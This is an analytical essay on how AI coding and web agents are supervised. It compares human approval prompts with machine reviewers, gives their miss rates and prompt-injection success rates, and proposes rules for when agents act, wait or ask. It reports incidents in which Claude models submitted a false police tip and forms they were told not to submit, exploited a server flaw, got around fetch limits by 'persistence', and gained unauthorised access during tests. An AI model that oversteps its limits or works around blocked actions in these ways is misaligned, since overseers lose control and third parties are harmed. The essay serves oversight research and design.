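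Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because the requests were different. The volunteers also had nothing else to do, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People miss more errors when errors are rare, as in the baggage-screening experiments, and coding agents rarely propose anything dangerous. People can therefore do better than 13.6%, though the conditions in Anthropic's experiment are closer to everyday use.

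Even experts can't always tell what a command will do. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but its effect depends on what is inside the script, which the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had flaws which would allow it. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to support a decision (a few cases involved both). People post about disasters and not about prompts that worked, so these counts can't be used to estimate how often approval fails.

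Developers who check their agents' code carefully aren't much more careful about approving actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully checked most or all of the code their agents wrote. Reviewing code doesn't replace reviewing actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

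Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also get more prompts. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving more without close review, for six of the seven types of action. These results are self-reported, and developers who have read about incidents may just be more honest about their habits. Still, the results give little reason to expect much from awareness training.

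In a study by Salerno and colleagues, practitioners said their scrutiny depended on time pressure, the importance of the task and how much they trusted the agent. This is partly reasonable, since a mistake in a throwaway script matters less than one in a payment system. Time pressure is a worse reason to vary scrutiny, because a command is no safer when there is a deadline.

Deciding rules in advance gives people time to think, but it is hard to write a rule for something they haven't imagined an agent doing. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that users wrote themselves stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a machine reviewer. Most of the actions that overreached went ahead because a person explicitly approved them when they came up.

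Another remedy is to let the agent make changes that the user can still undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of changed files instead of having to interpret a command. The agent can inspect the effects too. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, it noticed and reversed the harm in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in less often and the agent succeeded as often as before. Undoing changes can't help once the agent has read a password, so the system asks before the agent opens sensitive files. A tired user might also accept the final list without reading it, but she would have one list to read per session instead of a hundred prompts.

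### What machine reviewers miss

Anthropic also tested its machine reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, for example by deleting something it judged to be in the way. The reviewer let through about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

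In the same test, the quick filter alone missed 6.6% of these actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, so Anthropic let more of these actions through to keep interruptions rare. A false alarm does fairly little harm here because the agent usually tries another way, so the quick filter alone might be better for dangerous types of action.

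In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user can say much better than any model whether she agreed. A developer may be unable to work out what a long command does, but she can answer if asked whether she meant to delete the team's shared copies.

Amazon's version for Kiro asks the user when the machine reviewer is uncertain. In a week of internal use, fixed rules settled about 70% of actions. The reviewer checked the other 30%, taking a median of under a second, and sent about 2% of those to the user. Over 1,000 actions, that is about 6 prompts from the reviewer, compared with 158 prompts under the old arrangement.

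OpenAI uses a similar arrangement in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. A person would otherwise have had to answer requests for the remaining 720, but a machine reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

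In tests on artificial examples, OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. If that rate held for real actions and all seven denials were correct, the reviewer would miss slightly less than one harmful action per 10,000 actions. But this estimate covers only harm outside the sandbox, and artificial examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

Results vary with who runs the test. OpenAI found that its machine reviewer stopped 99.3% of artificial attacks in which a web page or file contained instructions meant to hijack the agent. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try attacks of this kind on both firms' products. Against an OpenAI model, 19% of the attacks succeeded with no approvals and 5.8% with the machine reviewer. The reviewer therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but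 well below 99.3%. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may already be out of date.

None of the attacks worked on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked on those models with approvals turned off, so this is little evidence of how well the machine reviewer stops attacks.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

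This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes by hand, so manual sessions may more often involve live systems, where an agent can do more damage. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 100 auto-mode sessions but only one in 300 manual ones, serious harm would occur in 2.4 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions and 2.1 of every 10,000 manual ones, and manual approval would look slightly safer. The real flagging rates may well be equal, in which case auto mode would still have the lower rate of serious harm, but the 6.3% and 2.4% don't show whether they are.

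Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers can make mistakes. OpenAI writes that testers misled its reviewer into approving commands, that nobody should treat it as a guarantee, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said the feature was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure. In August 2026, after the experiment with the testers, it still recommended that people review such changes themselves.

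Although the company had just found that testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, its advice makes sense if the person sees only a few requests, knows that they matter and takes the time to read them. A developer who turns on manual mode for a whole day's work will also get the hundred routine prompts, and she may be reviewing no better than the testers by the time the important one arrives.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, so many people now rely on the same machine reviewer. If it misjudges some type of command, it may make the same mistake for everyone until Anthropic corrects it, whereas careless users make different mistakes at different times.

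### Incidents and the checks that were missing

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's form and indicated that it might have information about a killing, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

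Apparently nobody had to approve the form before the model sent it. Almost anyone who saw the request would have recognised the problem, because doing so didn't require understanding a command. But nobody wants to watch a model try out random web pages, so a hard limit, such as a block on submitting forms to real sites, would have been more practical. The only check that worked was the police site's own spam filter.

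Anthropic also took until 7 October, 81 days after the tip, to tell the police, who hadn't known about it. Many developers might never find out about such an action, since only 20% of those in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit what their agents do.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups such cases into four kinds: Claude submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that should have required a token or payment, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified the government agencies involved.

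In another case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them. If the only safeguard was the wording of its task, then the missing check was again a limit that the system enforces. Models don't always follow written instructions. Among the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 56 involved an agent that failed to follow an explicit instruction.

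Anthropic describes most of these behaviours as persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't complete the task as given. This is a problem for any check that judges one action at a time, because an agent can respond to a blocked action by reaching the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings. That works whether or not the model persists, but the company can no longer see how its models behave on real websites in those tests.

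However, a limit has to work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had removed some of the models' safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. The tests relied on isolation for protection and had no backup when it failed. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards in its public products, including those in auto mode, would have added a layer of defence.

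Users can also remove a limit and forget to restore it. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a good reason to lift the protection for that one job, but there was no setting to turn it back on when the job was done.

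## By what criteria should an AI agent act, wait or ask?

An AI agent can read a file, email a customer and delete a database within a minute. One setting for everything it does will be too strict for some of these actions and too loose for others, so it makes more sense to choose an arrangement for each type of action. The evidence from other fields suggests six tests:

1. Can someone undo the harm, and if so, who and how soon? Compound's users returned fewer than half of the tokens that a faulty update had let them claim.
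2. Is there more time than a competent reviewer needs? When a power cut made many Waymo taxis ask for help at once, the staff couldn't keep up.
3. Can the reviewer see the error, using information that doesn't come from the agent? The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.
4. Could many decisions fail together? One fault at Knight Capital produced more than 4 million trades.
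5. Is the decision adverse to someone who didn't choose the system? Robodebt left people to disprove debts that software had calculated.
6. Could someone be manipulating the agent or the display? Thieves altered the page on which Bybit's staff approved a transfer.

### Applying the tests

A useful answer about undoing harm should include who would undo it and how quickly, such as "the database administrator, within two hours". It should also cover effects outside the system, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate problem because restoring the system doesn't remove them. An administrator can restore a deleted customer list from a backup, but can't recall 3,000 emails that the agent has sent.

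The time needed for review includes carrying out the decision as well as making it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Queues add to the delay. If an incident produced 5,000 alerts and staff could review only 50 a week, roughly the number Anthropic has reported, clearing them would take almost two years. Staff would presumably speed up in an emergency, but they would have to work a hundred times faster to finish within a week.

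*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how much independent information helps a reviewer catch errors. An AI reviewer checked drafts about companies' accounts and could look up lines in the original statements. It caught none of the planted errors without a lookup, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The study tested a model, not people, but a person who sees only the draft also has nothing to compare it with.

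People may also fail to use the information they have. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. One defect was in the code for refunds, and a good test was to enter a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Many participants instead reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work. Participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, so practice may help.

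Manipulation can make the answers to all the other tests wrong, because a hijacked agent may describe an irreversible payment as refundable. The description of the action should therefore come from a source other than the agent. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes an approval display for web-browsing agents that works out the action from the web page's structure, without using the agent's model. This protects against a hijacked model, but probably not against a false web page like the one Bybit's staff saw.

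### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | When it fits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic execution within hard limits | Each mistake does little harm, or waiting would do more harm than acting | Limits on each action and on the total |
| Execution with later audit | Someone can reverse mistakes, but only after finding them | A random sample, and staff who can reverse what they find |
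| Veto window | A reviewer has time to recognise a mistake, and going ahead is the better result if nobody answers | Someone on duty and a stop that works |
| Ratification by one person | The action is hard to undo or adverse to someone, and can wait | Independent evidence and enough time to read it |
| Ratification by two people | As above, but the loss could be very large or someone might deceive one reviewer | Separate evidence for each person |
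| Prohibition | The possible harm is severe and the agent doesn't need the power | A block that the agent can't remove |

These can be combined. For example, an agent might pay small refunds automatically, with an audit of every fiftieth payment.

If nobody is watching during a veto window, it delays correct actions without stopping wrong ones. The operator therefore has to decide whether the agent should act or wait when nobody answers. Suppose 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, a wrong action costs $500 and holding a correct one overnight costs $5. Without an answer, going ahead loses $10 per action on average and holding loses $4.90, so the agent should wait. If only 0.5% are wrong, going ahead loses $2.50 and holding loses about $4.98, so it should act.

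*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives the example of a customer who has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague to choose from a set of answers and uses a default if nobody replies in time. Leaving the other order in place would be a sensible default, since the customer can still cancel it.

An operator can also delay the start of the window until someone on duty opens the notice. An action proposed at midnight on a Saturday would then wait until someone had at least seen it.

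### Four tasks compared

The table applies the six tests to four things an agent might do. A production database holds the live data that a company's product runs on. Isolating a computer means cutting it off from the network so that an attacker can't use it to reach other machines.

| | Paying a refund of up to $50 | Deleting a production database | Isolating a computer during a cyberattack | Stopping a benefit |
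|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing it | Sometimes, but rarely worth the effort | Only from a working backup | Usually within minutes | The money, but not an eviction |
| Time available | Hours or days | Usually weeks | Minutes | Usually weeks |
| Can a reviewer see the error? | Sometimes | Yes, with usage records | Often not in time | Yes, with dated pay records |
| Failing together | Yes | Yes, if many services use it | Yes | Yes |
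| Adverse to someone who didn't choose it | No | Possibly the company's customers | Possibly the computer's users | Yes |
| Manipulation | Fake photographs | A hijacked agent | Faked signs of infection | False reports about a claimant |
| Arrangement | Automatic, within limits | Prohibition, or two people | Automatic for most computers | Ratification |

### Refunds and the need for a cumulative limit

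If 5% of $50 refunds are wrong and an employee catches 60% of those, checking every refund saves an average of $1.50 each, before subtracting the cost of her time, so it is rarely worthwhile. But when a refund is wrongly refused, the customer bears the harm, so the agent should pass proposed refusals to a person.

A limit of $50 per refund still allows 10,000 refunds of $50, which total $500,000. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day. Each is under the $100 limit, but together they cost $270, which exceeds the daily limit. A check that examines only one purchase at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is.

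The shop therefore needs a limit on the running total. Suppose it normally pays 200 refunds a day, averaging $30 each, for a total of $6,000. A daily limit of $10,000 leaves room for a busy day and would stop a series of $50 refunds after at most 200. A patient fraudster could still take $4,000 a day without exceeding the limit, or $120,000 in 30 days. Normal refunds over that period come to $180,000, so adding a 30-day limit of $210,000 would reduce the possible loss to $30,000. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, limits each payment and the rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, including pending payments.

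Agents spending from the same budget need a shared total. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The simulated company was willing to risk $250,000 a day in losses that it couldn't recover by cancelling orders. When a price alert led many agents to buy at once, every order stayed within its own limit, but the combined exposure to such losses averaged 2.4 times what the company would accept, and with 1,000 agents it was 48 times.

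A shared budget that the software checked before each order kept all 300 simulated runs within the limit. A circuit breaker worked less well because it reacted only to losses that had already happened, and when those losses were observed late, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit. But the shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and some of those it blocked might have been good purchases. It also depends on correct estimates of how much the company could recover from each order, which Mohammadi and Bindschaedler call the main unsolved problem.

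When the shop reaches its daily refund limit, an employee should see any pattern in the claims, such as 150 with the same photograph, as well as the next refund in the queue. A limit per customer also helps, because otherwise one person could use up the day's allowance and leave genuine customers waiting.

### Deleting a production database

An agent doing ordinary work does not need to delete a production database. Its account should lack permission to delete the database or its backups, because the agent might not follow a written instruction against doing so. Restoring even a good backup would lose any orders that customers placed after it was made.

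When a company retires a database, two people should approve the deletion using different evidence. One might check the usage records while the other restores the backup on a separate machine. If each catches 60% of wrong deletions and their errors are independent, 16% of wrong deletions get past both, compared with 40% if they rely on the same summary from the agent and miss the same ones.

The company can also make most of the process reversible. The agent could first block access to the database, and an engineer could delete it a month later if nothing had broken. Anyone who still needed the database would find that it had stopped working, so the company wouldn't have to rely on people seeing a notice. A month could still be too short for a database that people use only once a year.

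### Isolating a computer during a cyberattack

Suppose 10% of security alerts are real attacks, and waiting 20 minutes for a person allows 30% of those to spread, at a cost of $50,000 each. Waiting then costs an average of $1,500 per alert. If isolating a healthy laptop costs $200 in lost work, acting at once costs an average of $180 per alert, so the agent should isolate the laptop. But if the machine is a hospital's records server, and isolating it by mistake costs $20,000, acting at once costs an average of $18,000 per alert. In that case, the agent should call someone and perhaps block only the suspicious connection while it waits.

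*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has five minutes to handle an alert on a telecoms network. It fixes low-severity problems itself and passes high-severity ones to people. Severity may be a poor criterion in a cyberattack, because the worst attacks can leave the least time to ask a person. A better criterion is probably how much harm isolating the wrong machine would do.

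An attacker could fake signs of infection to make the agent disconnect a company's computers. The agent therefore needs a limit, such as 20 computers an hour. Reaching that limit should alert the staff on duty, because a real outbreak could also affect more than 20. If an engineer reconnects a computer, the agent shouldn't disconnect it again on the same evidence. The 737 MAX's software had a similar flaw, as it repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after the pilots had corrected it.

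### Stopping a benefit

The agency can usually bear the cost of waiting before it stops a benefit. If a claimant receives $300 a week, continuing to pay during a three-week review costs at most $900, even if the claim turns out to be invalid. If the agency stops the benefit by mistake, the claimant could lose their home.

The agent can collect documents and continue valid payments by itself, but a person should approve each decision to stop payments. The payment system should enforce this by rejecting any stop that lacks a recorded decision and specific evidence. A claimant's silence shouldn't count as agreement.

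A circuit breaker could suspend all stops if the agent proposed twice as many as usual in a week. Staff would then investigate a random sample before any took effect. This would help with an accidental fault, but not with a scheme like Robodebt, whose designers wanted a large increase in reviews.

### Published rules for when to ask

Under a simple rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), an agent should ask a person if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. This works well for the database. It works less well for the benefit, because a confident agent might treat stopping the payments as reversible, and stopping them costs the agency nothing. For refunds, the rule helps only if the budget applies to the running total. The rule could also make the agent ask too often, since even sending a routine email is irreversible.

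The rule relies on the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, which is often too high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also prove that, in their model, outcomes worsen as this estimate moves further from the truth in either direction. An overconfident agent makes more mistakes, while an underconfident one wastes people's time. A budget avoids this weakness. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends fixed limits on an agent's time, tool use and risk, at which it must stop, ask for help or reverse its changes.

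*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run automatically. Medium-risk ones go ahead while the operator is kept informed, and high-risk or irreversible ones need approval. If a reviewer doesn't answer in time, the request goes to someone else or the system uses a safe default. This scheme is more complete than Roitman's rule, but "high-risk" doesn't specify whose risk counts. Requiring approval for every high-risk action would also be dangerous if an attack might spread before anyone could respond.

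AWS recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasoning. That can save time, but it can also persuade them, as it seems to have done with many analysts in Anthropic's trial. Showing the evidence before the reasoning would be safer.

Huang and Zhou put the rules in a useful order. Software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows those someone has already judged safe, and sends everything else to a person. An action nobody anticipated therefore can't run without approval.

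A company can also relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This suits refunds, because there are enough of them to measure the agent's error rate. If 300 audited refunds contain no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 refunds without a mistake. Companies delete production databases too rarely to build up a similar record for those deletions.

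The record should consist of checked outcomes, not just approvals, because a tired reviewer may approve almost anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that training agents on users' approvals could worsen this problem by rewarding confident, easily skimmed summaries. Average accuracy can also mislead. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points, yet people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability target.

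### The case against fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. The paper considers how autonomy affects 14 values. For some values, such as efficiency, more autonomy could bring both benefits and risks. For privacy, safety and security, the paper concludes that the risks grow as people give up control. It finds no clear benefit from giving up control completely, and favors agents that leave people some control.

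In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading towards North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

Critics can reply that routine approval gives little protection. If users stop only about one in seven dangerous commands, an agent that asks permission for each is almost as dangerous as one that doesn't, and its users may feel safer than they are. Two of the authors largely accept this point in their later paper with Passi, arguing that supervising agents weakens the attention and skills that supervision requires. They want developers and employers to give supervisors much better support, which might help, but they don't measure how much.

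The people who handled the 1980 alarm had separate sources of information and knew how much was at stake, unlike a developer answering her hundredth prompt of the day. The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of a few grave decisions, but a weak argument for asking them to approve every command.

The definition determines how much the argument rules out. An agent that writes and runs code in a sandbox stays within constraints set in advance, even if nobody approves its commands. But the paper's scale of autonomy puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top level, which would include most coding agents. The argument seems much stronger against removing the constraints than against removing the approval prompts.

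### When the tests conflict

Sometimes an agent has only seconds to decide whether to take an irreversible action. Suppose it detects malicious software encrypting a company's main server, and the only way to stop it is to cut the power, which would destroy some data. A person ought to approve this but can't do so in time.

The company can resolve this by giving the agent authority in advance. If cutting the power costs $100,000 and always stops the attack, while an attack that continues costs $2 million, the agent should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above 5%. Managers can debate these figures before an attack, when there is still time. The F-16's ground-collision system has the same kind of authority, because its designers decided in advance when it may take control from the pilot.

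An agent's authority to act without approval should be narrow. It might cover one server, require two independent signs of an attack, and expire after 90 days so that someone has to reconsider it. The agent should also use the least damaging action that gives people time to respond. If disconnecting the server's storage would stop an attacker from encrypting files, the agent doesn't need to cut the power.

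Urgent decisions can also harm someone. A bank that suspects fraud may need to freeze an account immediately, although the customer may be innocent and have rent to pay. The freeze could end after 24 hours unless an employee confirms it, so that the customer isn't left without money because nobody reviewed the case. The bank would need staff on duty at weekends, or a thief could wait for the freeze to end.

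Gathering good evidence also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* counted each lookup as three minutes, so the nine lookups that caught every error would take 27 minutes. If an action can wait only ten minutes, there is time for three lookups, which caught about half the errors. The operator then has to choose between a weaker check and a longer delay.

### Testing an arrangement

An operator can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors, and some US regulators already require this in other fields. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray pictures. Clinical laboratories have to test samples with known results alongside patient samples. The operator of an AI agent can plant a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

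The planted errors should vary in how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that machine reviewers of scientific papers usually caught more blatant errors than subtle ones, so a test with only blatant errors would overstate a reviewer's ability. The test should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best machine reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. An approver might similarly fail to notice that an agent's plan lacks a backup.

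The pooled result is a good argument for using different machine reviewers together. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and pooling the reviewers' findings would combine their false alarms too.

If an operator uses several checks, the most important figure is the share of errors planted as a test that get past all of them. For example, if a machine reviewer stops 85 of 100 dangerous actions and a person stops 3 of the remaining 15, then 12 get through. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report this figure for the agents they use internally. They found published tests of the companies' automated monitors, but no published tests of the staff who review what the monitors flag. They also expect tests with planted errors to overstate how often errors are caught in real work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

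Operators should also check whether a reviewer's overrides were correct. If she blocks 40 actions in a month, a colleague can check how many were really wrong. If the number of overrides falls, the agent may have improved or the reviewer may have stopped paying attention, and planted errors can help show which. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer judged on her time could leave each request open while she does something else. They suggest a break, a change of task or more training for a reviewer who misses planted errors.

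Staff should rehearse stopping the agent too. The operator can start a harmless test run without warning staff and measure how long they take to notice it, decide what to do and shut it down. Some rehearsals should take place at night. Some should interrupt the agent halfway through a job, because stopping a transfer after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other could cause a new problem. Staff need a procedure to rehearse, and Knight Capital had none for disconnecting its faulty router.

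The operator should decide beforehand which results will widen or narrow the agent's authority. The shop might raise its refund limit from $50 to $75 if fewer than 3% of 2,000 audited refunds are wrong, and return to ratification if more than 8% are. It should start a new record when it changes the model, because the old results may not apply to the new one.

Software can narrow an agent's authority automatically when results get worse. A person should have to approve any change that widens it, as *AESP* requires. Extra permissions granted for a job should expire when the job ends, so that nobody has to remember to remove them.
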